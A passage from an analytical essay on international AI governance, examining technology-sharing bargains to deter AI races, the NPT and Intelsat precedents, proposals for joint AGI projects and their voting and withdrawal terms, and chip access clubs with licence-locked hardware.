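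The amount of sharing matters for the same reason. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard that is weak, or whose rival is only moderately hostile, leaves a risky technology alone until it has caught up with the leader. A leader that shares too much could therefore cause the danger it wanted to avoid. *The IAEA Solution* avoids this by having the leader hand over exactly one unit for each discovery it makes. Real discoveries do not come in units, so Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule.

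### Why money can fail where knowledge works

It would be simpler for the leader to pay the laggard to stay out of the race, which Stafford and Trager also tested. A paid laggard does no research and learns nothing, so each of the leader's discoveries widens the gap. The wider the gap, the less the leader fears a race and the less it is willing to pay. If the laggard would drop out of a race once it fell too far behind, the leader can eventually stop paying without consequences.

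The laggard can see this coming, so it does better to start racing shortly before the payments end, while it still has a chance. But the leader can see that coming too and stops paying a little earlier, which gives the laggard a reason to start earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so even the first payment isn't worth making. One large payment in advance is no better, because the laggard can take the money and race.

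Shared knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the gap constant. The laggard's threat to resume research is equally serious in every period, so the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing.

Stafford and Trager also find cases in which either money or shared technology can persuade the laggard not to race, and cases in which only money can. Payments fail when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off, because the laggard can predict with some confidence when the payments will end. When discoveries are rare, even the last stage before the leader stops paying can last so long that the laggard prefers to keep collecting the money. With payments, unlike with sharing, an unexpected quarrel becomes less likely to restart the race as the gap between the countries grows.

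Governments have a poor record of giving the money they promise, even when no rival is involved. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*).

The model's case for sharing knowledge assumes that a state needs only knowledge to race, which does not fit AI well. A laggard also needs chips and engineers, and Dennis and colleagues point out that data and algorithms have limited value without them. Suppose the United States shared its older training methods with China but kept tightening its chip controls, as it did in November 2026. The gap in knowledge would stay constant while the gap in computing power grew, and China's threat to resume racing would weaken, much as it does when the leader pays in cash.

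Shared technology is also an incentive only if the laggard cannot get it by other means. In Gan's model, for example, the follower had made most of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. A laggard that learns so much without an agreement has little reason to give up research in exchange for the same knowledge. The leader would have to keep its older discoveries secret before it could use them as an incentive, but AI companies publish some of theirs and lose others when researchers change jobs.

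### Cheating in secret

So far, each state could see everything the other did. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions. In each, one state cannot see what the other is doing.

In one of them, the laggard can do research in secret. If all goes well, it overtakes the leader, and if not, it still receives the leader's older discoveries. But it cannot make much use of its own discoveries without giving itself away, and an accident would also expose it. For some parameter values, secret research is worthwhile, and a leader that expects it refuses to share at all. The laggard stays honest even when unwatched if transformative AI is many periods away, or if accidents are likely or very harmful. In those cases, secret research would mean spending money and running risks for a small chance of winning, when the laggard would receive a growing stock of knowledge anyway.

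In the other extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one unit every K periods, whatever its progress. A run of bad luck can close the gap, leaving the leader with nothing to hand over when the next unit is due. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the bargain collapses. The risk of collapse never disappears, but the bargain can still be worth starting if θ is low and discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable.

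According to Stafford and Trager, a little cheating by the laggard may even help, by making it more willing to sign without frightening the leader. They expect large-scale cheating to be visible because it requires hiring people and acquiring resources. This is more true of large training runs than of small teams working on algorithms. Neither extension covers the case in which both sides are unable to monitor each other. The United States and China would start in that position if they agreed to share technology but not to allow inspections.

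### The nuclear precedent

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is an earlier bargain of this kind. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could increase greatly within a decade. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them. Stafford and Trager give the NPT part of the credit for keeping the number low.

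Civilian help was a later addition to the treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty to stop the spread of weapons technology. Other states, including allies of the superpowers, objected that it would permanently divide the world into states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Some were close to being able to build a bomb, so their objections carried weight. The superpowers began revising the text in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article III of the revised text requires that inspections not hamper peaceful nuclear work, and Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses.

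Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. The nuclear powers made concessions because several states might soon have built nuclear weapons, and most other states accepted because they were not that close. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. He argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it was not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons. It was also willing to help some states that did not join.

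Swango's last point matters more for self-enforcement than what the negotiators intended. If outsiders get the same help as members, a member loses nothing by leaving, so M − O, in the terms used earlier, is close to zero. Most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements only after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whose study Stafford and Trager cite, finds that the prospect of civilian technology then persuaded some states to join.

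The help may also have spread the ability to build weapons. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Matthew Fuhrmann, Matthew Kroenig, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow as evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek and eventually acquire nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann also finds that states that join the NPT are less likely to start a weapons programme. Neither pattern proves cause and effect, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors, and one that doesn't has little to lose by signing.

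Even so, the model gives a reason to take the danger seriously. When technology is shared, the leader keeps its side of the agreement because the laggard can still race. A 2004 UN report estimated that at least 40 states had the industrial and scientific base to build nuclear weapons at relatively short notice if the treaty's constraints no longer applied. An agreement to share AI technology would similarly leave its members better equipped to race if it collapsed than they were when they signed.

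The precedent is also weaker for AI than it looks. The nuclear powers had already won their race, so they did not have to ask other states to let them win. Many non-nuclear states also had allies who promised to defend them, and Stafford and Trager accept that these security guarantees were part of what those states received. The United States could hardly offer China such a guarantee.

### Which benefits can a leader take back?

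Recent proposals for AI apply the idea mainly to countries that are not in the race. Dennis and colleagues define AI benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. A leading state could share money, access to finished AI systems, or resources such as chips, data and expertise, and could make any of these conditional on safety rules. Dennis and colleagues compare this with Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful nuclear technology.

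Proposals differ on whether countries should have to give something in return for the benefits. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, combine economic redistribution and technology transfers with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals for safety agreements and treat incentives as one of five processes involved. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends training, knowledge sharing and resources for developing countries, modelled on assistance from the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization, with the stated purpose of narrowing the divide between rich and poor countries. Such aid may be worth giving for its own sake, but it can help enforce an agreement only if a country can lose it.

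Whether a country can lose a benefit depends on the form the benefit takes. A provider can at any time withdraw rented cloud computing or access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers use a model that stays on the provider's servers. But Dennis and colleagues warn that capabilities can become practically impossible to restrict or recall once they have spread widely.

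| Benefit | What the provider can do after a breach | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| API access or rented computing | Cut it off at once | Whatever it has already made with it |
| Regular payments | Stop the next payment | The money it has received |
| A supply of older methods | Stop sharing new ones | Everything it has learned |
| Training for engineers | End the programme | The skills |
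| Chips delivered to the recipient | Refuse further deliveries | The chips |
| Downloadable model weights | Withhold later versions | The model |

A leader that worries about the other country cheating will prefer to offer the benefits at the top of the table, but these do little to stop the leader itself from cheating. A country that rents access to an AI system does not learn how to build one, so it falls further behind each year, and the leader has less reason to keep the access open. The model's conclusion about cash also applies here. Benefits further down the table, such as methods and skills, preserve the recipient's ability to retaliate, but the provider cannot take them back. A steady supply of older methods is a compromise, because the recipient keeps what it has learned but still has future deliveries to lose.

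A provider has far more leverage than a small country with no prospect of racing, whatever form the sharing takes. Dennis and colleagues describe how a recipient might come to depend on foreign AI for its growth and public services, and how the provider could then threaten to cut it off unless it changed an unrelated policy. A leading state could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to lift the restriction as a reward. Such an agreement might last for years, but the weaker side would have good reason to look for a way out.

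A lagging country may be able to get the technology from a rival supplier. Minnich (2025), in *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer*, raises the possibility that competition between the two powers will make it easier for low-income countries to obtain technology and bargain over it. That would help those countries but weaken enforcement, because a threat to withdraw American models means little to a government that can switch to Chinese ones. Free models also weaken the threat. Dennis and colleagues observed in early 2025 that most of the world could already use downloadable models near the frontier, which makes some benefit sharing redundant. Withdrawal would hurt most if the United States and China agreed to withhold the same things from the same offenders, but neither has proposed that.

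Between the two powers, the most valuable benefit might be reassurance about what happens after the race. Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing could make countries less likely to race by making losing seem less harmful. In Stafford and Trager's model, if that harm is reduced for both sides, the bargain fails because the leader stops worrying too. Reducing it for the laggard alone makes the bargain easier to sustain. If κ is 1 for the laggard and still 4 for the leader, the bargain holds at a gap of one as well as two.

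To persuade a lagging country not to race, the leader would have to make a convincing promise not to use transformative AI against it. Powell identified a weakness in promises by rising states, which is that they may break them once they are stronger. A cautious laggard would therefore want something more, such as part-ownership of the winning system.

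## What would a country lose by leaving a joint AI project?

In a joint project, several governments pay for one effort to build the most advanced AI and share the results. Most proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that humans do. Part-ownership would give a country a claim on the most advanced system before anyone has built it. A member that left would risk losing the money it has invested, its share of future returns, its votes, the staff it has pooled with the others, and access to a model that it might not be able to build alone.

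Some of these give a member more reason to stay than others. Money already spent matters only if the country would recover it by staying. Votes matter only while there are still important decisions to make. Pooling staff can even make leaving easier, because a country's engineers take home what they have learned. Future returns and access to the model are the strongest reasons to stay, but their strength depends on what the country could achieve by itself.

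### Who would own an "Intelsat for AGI"?

One unusually concrete plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. It includes a draft treaty for a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress and expects to be wrong about many of the specifics.

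| Holder | Share of equity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion to its share |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion to their shares |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Half divided equally, half by population |
| Anyone else who buys in | 23% | Sold in stages; companies may buy but get no votes |

Voting power is proportional to equity. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include which company builds the models, what limits to put on the models' values, when to deploy a model or release its weights, whether an outside country is in good standing, and how to amend or enforce the treaty. The United States could block any of them,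 because everyone else together has 48% of the votes. To pass one, it would need almost 15 more percentage points of the vote, about as much as the eight other founders hold between them.

This limit on American power is weaker than it looks. Shares held by companies would carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, just over two-thirds. It would have the same proportion of the votes before anyone bought any of the 23%. Only the six-founder rule would stop the United States from taking major decisions alone, and that rule appears in MacAskill's summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty.

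Members would also promise not to train frontier models outside the project, with the limit set in the draft at 10^27 operations. A member could exceed it only with the project's approval and oversight, to ensure that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. Approving such a run is not on the list of major decisions, so the draft, read literally, would let the United States use its own majority to approve a run by an American company. Its partners could argue that this was a question of enforcement, but the United States could block enforcement too.

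MacAskill would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse. If China bought 20% of the equity, it would still need the support of most of the American allies to block a major decision. Joining on these terms would give a cautious country that is behind in AI a share of the profits, but little say in how the winning system behaves.

### What the draft treaty would take from a leaver

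The draft treaty lists what members and non-members receive, and a country that left would lose the difference. The treaty has no withdrawal clause, so it does not specify how much notice a member must give or whether it would keep, sell or forfeit its shares.

| | Member country | Leaver that does no frontier training | Leaver that trains its own frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Yes | No | No |
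| Profits | In proportion to investment | A small share of the 10% | None |
| Right to buy frontier chips | Yes | Not included | Not included |
| Paid access to released models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trade in AI products | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pledge not to use AI against its sovereignty | Yes | Yes | No |

A typical founder's income would fall steeply. If 190 countries were in good standing, one with 1% of the world's population would receive about 0.08% of the profits, compared with an average of almost 1.9% for the eight smaller founders. Their alternatives are also poor, since Forethought warns that countries shut out of an American project risk, at worst, total disempowerment.

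The penalties, such as a ban on AI trade, would hurt the United States far less than New Zealand, because most of the companies that might build the project's models are American. The United States would also have little reason to leave formally, because it can block enforcement only while it is a member. If it wanted to break the ban on outside training, it would do better to break it as a member than to leave first. MacAskill adds physical safeguards for that case, including data centres in several countries, kill switches and model weights divided among the founders.

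### How Intelsat lost its hold on its members

America's allies joined Intelsat on American terms because they had no good alternative. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, traces the project to May 1961, when President Kennedy announced plans for a global satellite system. Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build it with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, and it had ordered the first satellite before the partners signed an agreement in 1964. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was not good enough. They negotiated as a bloc for the best deal they could get.

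The United States could have built the satellites by itself. But it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries, and imposing the network on those countries would have undermined that goal. It also needed other countries to host ground stations and reserve radio frequencies for satellites.

Members contributed capital and paid usage charges. In return they got satellite service, a return on their capital, and free access to inventions and technical data. Each member's companies also received contracts in proportion to its investment, if they could compete on price and quality.

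Votes depended on how much each country was likely to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members would dilute this share, but never below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States needed support from at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

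The allies accepted American control partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, and American negotiators tried to make the interim agreement last as long as possible. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat in a transition that lasted until 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems.

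Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. When alternatives appeared, countries could use them without leaving Intelsat. Domestic satellites began to compete in the 1970s, regional systems such as Eutelsat and ArabSat followed in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took over calls between fixed points in the 1990s. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination meant that poor countries got the same cuts. Rich countries saw less reason to support this arrangement, and the end of the Cold War removed one of the United States' reasons for doing so. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

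By then, membership was worth little more than what members could get by leaving. An AGI project could lose its hold for the opposite reason, if the leader becomes too strong rather than too weak. MacAskill's draft treaty is also interim, and members would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if its dominance grows. After AGI, the allies might be asking for votes from a country that no longer needs their help, which is Powell's problem of the rising state. A satellite network also needed ground stations in other countries, whereas an AI model can run without any foreign government's consent.

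### What leaving would cost under other designs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership with computing clusters on American soil. The United States would probably make the final decisions after consulting its allies. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, whose partners are ranked in tiers that reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how soon they get the aircraft. An ally that disagreed with a decision could always withdraw, but it would lose its place in the queue for new models and its companies' chance of contracts. It might also lose its supply of advanced chips, because manufacturers could eventually sell them only to the project. Allies would have no vote, so their main influence would be the threat to withdraw, which works only if the United States would be worse off without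 them.

A Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would have the widest monopoly. In the version that Scholefield and colleagues describe, only the consortium could develop models trained with more than 10^24 operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 20 times MAGIC's limit, by Belfield's figures. A country that left but respected the limit could not build anything close to a modern frontier model. A country that ignored the limit would lose much less, since a hidden cluster could perform 10^24 operations within days.

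A country would lose least by leaving under the model in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world would buy their shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any single country. A government that left would sell its shares, giving up its votes and future profits but receiving the market price. Buying the shares would not have required it to stop its own AI projects, and Bostrom is certain that shares alone would not persuade America's rivals to stop theirs at present.

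The shares might still encourage good behaviour. The United States can freeze or seize foreign-owned assets in a security crisis, so a rival with a large holding would have some reason to avoid one. The shares also give investors some protection against the United States, because its constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. A treaty is easier to escape, because Congress can override it with a later law. Bostrom points out that the United States cut its wartime allies off from nuclear technology in 1946, despite having promised Britain in writing that cooperation would continue. He accepts that no legal protection can withstand enough political pressure.

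Europe's plans for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, are more modest and closer to being built. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made the comparison in February 2025 when she announced a fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025). The EU began the selection process for the gigafactories in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

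Countries that join the EU's AI gigafactory plan would receive computing capacity in proportion to their contributions, according to Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro*. A country that pulled out would lose that capacity, but it could rent or build some elsewhere. France has already signalled that it wants to develop its site alone. The plan calls for up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the European Commission, which can so far commit only about €1 billion.

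The European Future AI Initiative resembles CERN more closely. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a non-profit laboratory that a consortium of states would own. It would have more than €1 billion in resources, of which companies would contribute €800 million in money, computing time and engineering help. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start.

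The seven governments are also considering a contribution of 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running non-stop, or roughly a ninth of a gigafactory. According to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, this would let researchers share resources instead of building everything separately in each country. A country that left would lose its say over the laboratory and its researchers' access to the other members' machines. It would forfeit no profits and would no longer have to make its own contribution. The founders favour open science, so a former member might still be able to use the results for free, but they have not yet settled the licences.

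### When the leader would do better alone

The smaller members of a US-led project would have few alternatives, so its survival would depend mainly on whether the United States stayed. Suppose that whoever builds AGI first wins a prize worth 100, and that the joint project is sure to win. If the United States holds 52% of the equity, its stake is worth 52. With a 45% chance of winning alone, it would expect only 45 from leaving, so it stays. As a breakthrough approaches, American companies acquire more of the chips and methods they need. Once the country's chance of winning alone reaches 70%, leaving is worth 70 and becomes the better choice.

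If the joint project might fail too, the United States should compare its chance of succeeding alone with the project's chance. It stays as long as its own chance is no more than 52% of the project's. Its decision therefore depends on how much the partners add to the project's chance, and they probably add less towards the end.

| Situation | Staying is worth | Going alone is worth | The United States |
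|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough far off | 52 | 45 | Stays |
| Breakthrough near | 52 | 70 | Leaves |
| Breakthrough near, joint project worth 135 | 70.2 | 70 | Just stays |
| Breakthrough near, partners reduce the solo value by 26% | 52 | 51.8 | Just stays |
| Breakthrough far off, delays cost the project 14% of its value | 44.7 | 45 | Just leaves |

The numbers are illustrative, but the partners can do the same calculation. If the eight allies see an even chance that the United States will leave before the project pays off, and expect to get nothing if it does, their 15% is worth only 7.5 to them. That gives them less reason to contribute money and their best engineers, which makes the project less valuable to the United States as well. An American government as confident of its lead as Trump's might already put the value of going alone close to 70.

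A 70% stake would be enough to keep the United States in, but it is not a good solution because it would also give the country more than two-thirds of the votes. Bostrom's version offers the leader better terms without extra votes, because the host state can tax the company. If foreigners owned 48% of an American AGI company, and the United States collected its 21% federal corporate tax on all the profits, about 62% of the profits would stay in the country. That is more than the 52% from ownership alone, but less than the 70% that would be enough to keep the United States in.

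Forethought's plan relies more on making the joint project bigger. MacAskill suggests training runs that are, for example, three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, which gives even the United States a reason to share the cost. Governments could also order chips years in advance and commission power plants. It is unclear whether these measures would make the project worth 35% more. The partners' money is most useful before a big run, and if the United States can take the results with it when it leaves, the run also increases the value of going alone.

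The partners could instead make going alone less attractive. The Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC provide parts of the chip supply chain that nobody can currently replace. MacAskill lists several threats the partners could make, such as refusing to supply the United States, supplying China instead, or banning their citizens from working on American projects. Some countries might even threaten to attack data centres. He argues that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States has to give up so little to take part in the project. That is plausible if going alone is worth 45. If it is worth 70, the United States would lose 18 by staying and would probably test the threats.

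Refusing to supply the United States with chips or chipmaking machines would also take time to work, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. Forethought's Intelsat report accepts that the United States could stop depending on foreign suppliers once it owns enough chips to develop AGI. Belfield adds that East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China. MacAskill's plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make China more likely to join.

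MacAskill expects the threats to become more plausible if governments believe that AI will soon improve extremely fast, since countries outside the winning project would fear losing all their power. But the same belief makes going alone more attractive to the leader, so it would keep the United States in the project only if leaving looked dangerous enough. A 26% chance that going alone would end in a war or accident that destroyed the prize would have the same effect as the embargo in the table.

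Another reply is to stage the returns. MacAskill would sell equity in stages to pay for successive training runs, while Belfield would let members decide on each new cluster separately, probably every one to two years. Stages protect the partners, who can stop paying if the leader seems ready to leave. They also limit how much the leader has already collected when it decides whether to leave. If the United States had already received 20 of its 52, it would have only 32 left to lose, so by Ray's reasoning the project should pay out late. Even then, the United States would have no more than 52 at stake. To keep a leader that could get 70 alone, the project would also need something worth at least 18 that the leader would lose by leaving.

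### Leaks and slow decisions

Critics of joint projects worry that involving too many governments would slow them down. In the example, if delays reduce the project's value by just 14%, the United States would do better to leave even when a breakthrough is far off. Bostrom doubts that a "CERN for AGI" could keep up with a private company or a national project. The F-35 programme, which Belfield uses as a model, is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

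Intelsat is some evidence that countries can set up a joint project quickly. It took only two years to go from an American law to an international agreement, and five more to reach global coverage. But few countries took part in the first negotiations, and the United States could have managed without their technology. For AI, it needs its allies more, so they may hold out for better terms.

MacAskill wants a monopoly on AGI partly so that the project could slow down or pause, even for just a few months, when its models became dangerous. A project with a large lead can do this and stay ahead, but when a competitor is close behind, each month spent negotiating makes going alone more attractive to whoever is ahead.

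More members also mean more people who could leak secrets. A stolen model would reduce the project's value and let countries outside it get what only members are supposed to have. Bostrom asks how a project with staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could prevent espionage. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, but also notes that several of the other spies were American.

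Belfield would hold the project to the standards of secret government work. Staff might need intrusive background checks, permission to travel, and to work in windowless rooms without their phones. He expects such rules to make hiring harder and research slower. He would also put the clusters inside the United States and have American security agencies guard them. That may be the best protection against spies, but it would give control of the partners' most valuable shared property to the member most able to continue without them.

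## Does access to shared chips and computing power hold members in?

Shares in a joint project bring a return only if the project succeeds, whereas chips and computing power are useful from the first day. In an access club, members receive advanced chips, time on shared machines or the use of a model for as long as they follow the rules. Access raises the value of membership (M), and an excluded country has only what it can make or buy elsewhere (O). Such a club can hold a country that has no other supplier, but it has less hold on a country building its own chip industry and almost none on the country that supplies the chips.

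### What trade bans did for the Montreal Protocol

The usual precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members by 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993. They later extended the import ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member that showed it obeyed the treaty's limits could be exempted from the restrictions, so the penalty depended more on a country's conduct than on its membership.

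Barrett argues that the trade restrictions changed the choice governments faced. Suppose obeying the treaty costs a country 6, while staying outside costs it 1 for every member it can no longer trade with. The country does better outside if the treaty has three members, but better inside if it has seven, and each new member raises the cost of staying out. Such a treaty needs enough members at the start, and the Montreal Protocol could take effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Barrett also argues that the threat to restrict trade was believable because members gained from the bans, which kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

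Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and none has withdrawn. Duncan Brack, who studied its trade measures for Chatham House in the 1990s, concluded that they had widened participation. But they were not the only reason countries joined. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after the members had set up a fund to help poorer countries with their costs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States stood to gain from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if it acted alone. The trade bans therefore had to outweigh only a modest cost, whereas a government that gave up frontier AI would give up far more.

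The members also limited exports of the chemicals from Russia, itself a member, after it warned in 1995 that it would miss a deadline. Donors later paid to help close its factories, and Russia stopped production in 2000.

Members of a chip club could make a stronger threat of exclusion than members of the Montreal Protocol, but they would have less reason to carry it out. The threat would be stronger because very few countries can make advanced AI chips, while many could make ozone-depleting chemicals. However, the Montreal trade bans protected members' producers from outside competition, whereas when a government excludes a country from a chip club, its own chipmakers lose a customer.

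### Two plans for a chip club

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would let a country import state-of-the-art chips only if an international AI agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Governments could likewise deny large concentrations of chips to domestic developers that did not submit to oversight. The plan would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number. Random audits and a record of each transfer would follow.

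Chips may suit such a scheme better than nuclear equipment does. According to Belfield, each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few governments could therefore run the club. He accepts that his plans would make much less sense if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large concentrations of chips.

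The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses access to computing power to support a halt in frontier development, so members would get chips mainly for running existing models. They could still train new models below the treaty's limit, but would need approval for any run above 10^22 operations. The coalition would control exports of chips and the inputs for making them, and would disrupt an outsider's attempt to build superintelligence if necessary.

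In a public discussion of the draft, a co-author had little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms and expected governments to negotiate hard over them, but doubted that leaving would be attractive. A member would get chips to run existing models, while an outsider would get none or would risk having the coalition disrupt its AI work. This reasoning assumes that at least some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence.

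The argument that access holds members in is also more convincing for other countries than for the United States and China, which would lead the coalition as the first members of its executive council. If one left, the other would have to organise the punishment of a great power while the coalition was losing half its leadership. The treaty would offer the United States little access it did not already have, so an American government would need other reasons to stay, such as fear of an AI race.

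### How long exclusion hurts

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute as a member of the club and could have 40 on its own. Its outside supply grows by 20% a year, while its allocation from the club stays the same. The outside supply would reach 48 units after one year, 69 after three and 99.5 after five, almost as much as the country has as a member.

The club would stop deterring cheating before then. If cheating is worth 30 units to the country and is certain to be discovered, the threat of exclusion deters it only while the country would lose at least 30 units by being excluded. That loss is 60 units at the start and 31 after three years. Soon after that, the country would gain by cheating, although it would not want to leave openly for almost two more years.

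The club can last longer if its computing power grows too. If the member's total rises by 10% a year, its outside supply takes ten and a half years to catch up, and if the total rises by 20%, it never does. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 could use 10,000 times more compute than GPT-4 did, so a country without new chips could soon be far behind. A club that supports a halt is less attractive, because its members do not need ever more chips for training.

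These calculations assume that a country loses 60 units on the day it leaves. If the club delivered those units as chips, the country could keep them. Suppose a fifth of them wear out or become obsolete each year. After one year, the country has 48 units left from the old chips and 48 of its own, or 96 in total. After three years, it is back to almost 100. It is never more than five units short, so refusing to deliver new chips would hardly punish it. To punish a country that holds the chips itself, the club would need a way to disable them.

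### Chips that need permission to run

One proposal is to build chips that work only with a renewable licence. The licence is a short coded message that permits a set amount of computation or period of use. The chip checks the message's digital signature against a key stored in the chip, and stops or slows down when the licence runs out. The operator can load the licence from a file, so the chip needs no internet connection. An expelled country would keep its chips but could not use them for long without new licences.

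Renewal also makes punishment easier, because the other members need only withhold their signatures, not send anyone to the data centre. Who can punish whom depends on which signatures the chip requires.

| Whose consent renewal needs | Who can stop a member's chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | The United States | Nobody can punish the United States |
| Both the United States and China | Either of them | A quarrel over something else could shut down both countries' chips |
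| Any three of five members | Three members together | A cheater with two friends keeps its chips |
| Any four of five members | Two members together | Two members can demand favours from the rest |

Requiring consent from both powers would come closest to making an agreement between them enforce itself, provided that chips in American data centres had the same lock. Each country would then have its computing power at stake, which is also why both would probably refuse. A shorter licence would leave a cheater less time to compute after its partners found out, but it would also give those partners more frequent chances to make unrelated demands.

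The lock would have to withstand a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. Copying the stored key would not help the government, because the key can only check signatures, not produce them. The government might instead alter the chip so that it skips the check. The scheme would also not cover most chips already sold.

Suspicion could also put buyers off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. If the US government openly controlled licence renewals, Chinese buyers would have even more reason to prefer slower chips made at home.

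### Why dependence invites escape

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe the general problem in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). International networks often run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it to watch other countries or cut them off. One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure. Farrell and Newman expect countries that fear this to look for ways to avoid the hub.

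An access club that threatens to exclude members can therefore speed up the growth of their outside options. If such threats led the country in the example to expand its own supply by 40% a year, membership would lose its advantage after 2.7 years instead of five. The club would do better to supply its members reliably and rarely threaten to exclude them.

China is already reducing its dependence on foreign chips. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the government had issued guidance requiring new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The guidance gives Chinese chipmakers more customers and reduces the harm the United States could do by cutting off supply later. But China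 has not ended its dependence. Its technology companies kept renting American chips in other countries, which suggests that they could not get all the computing power they wanted from domestic ones.

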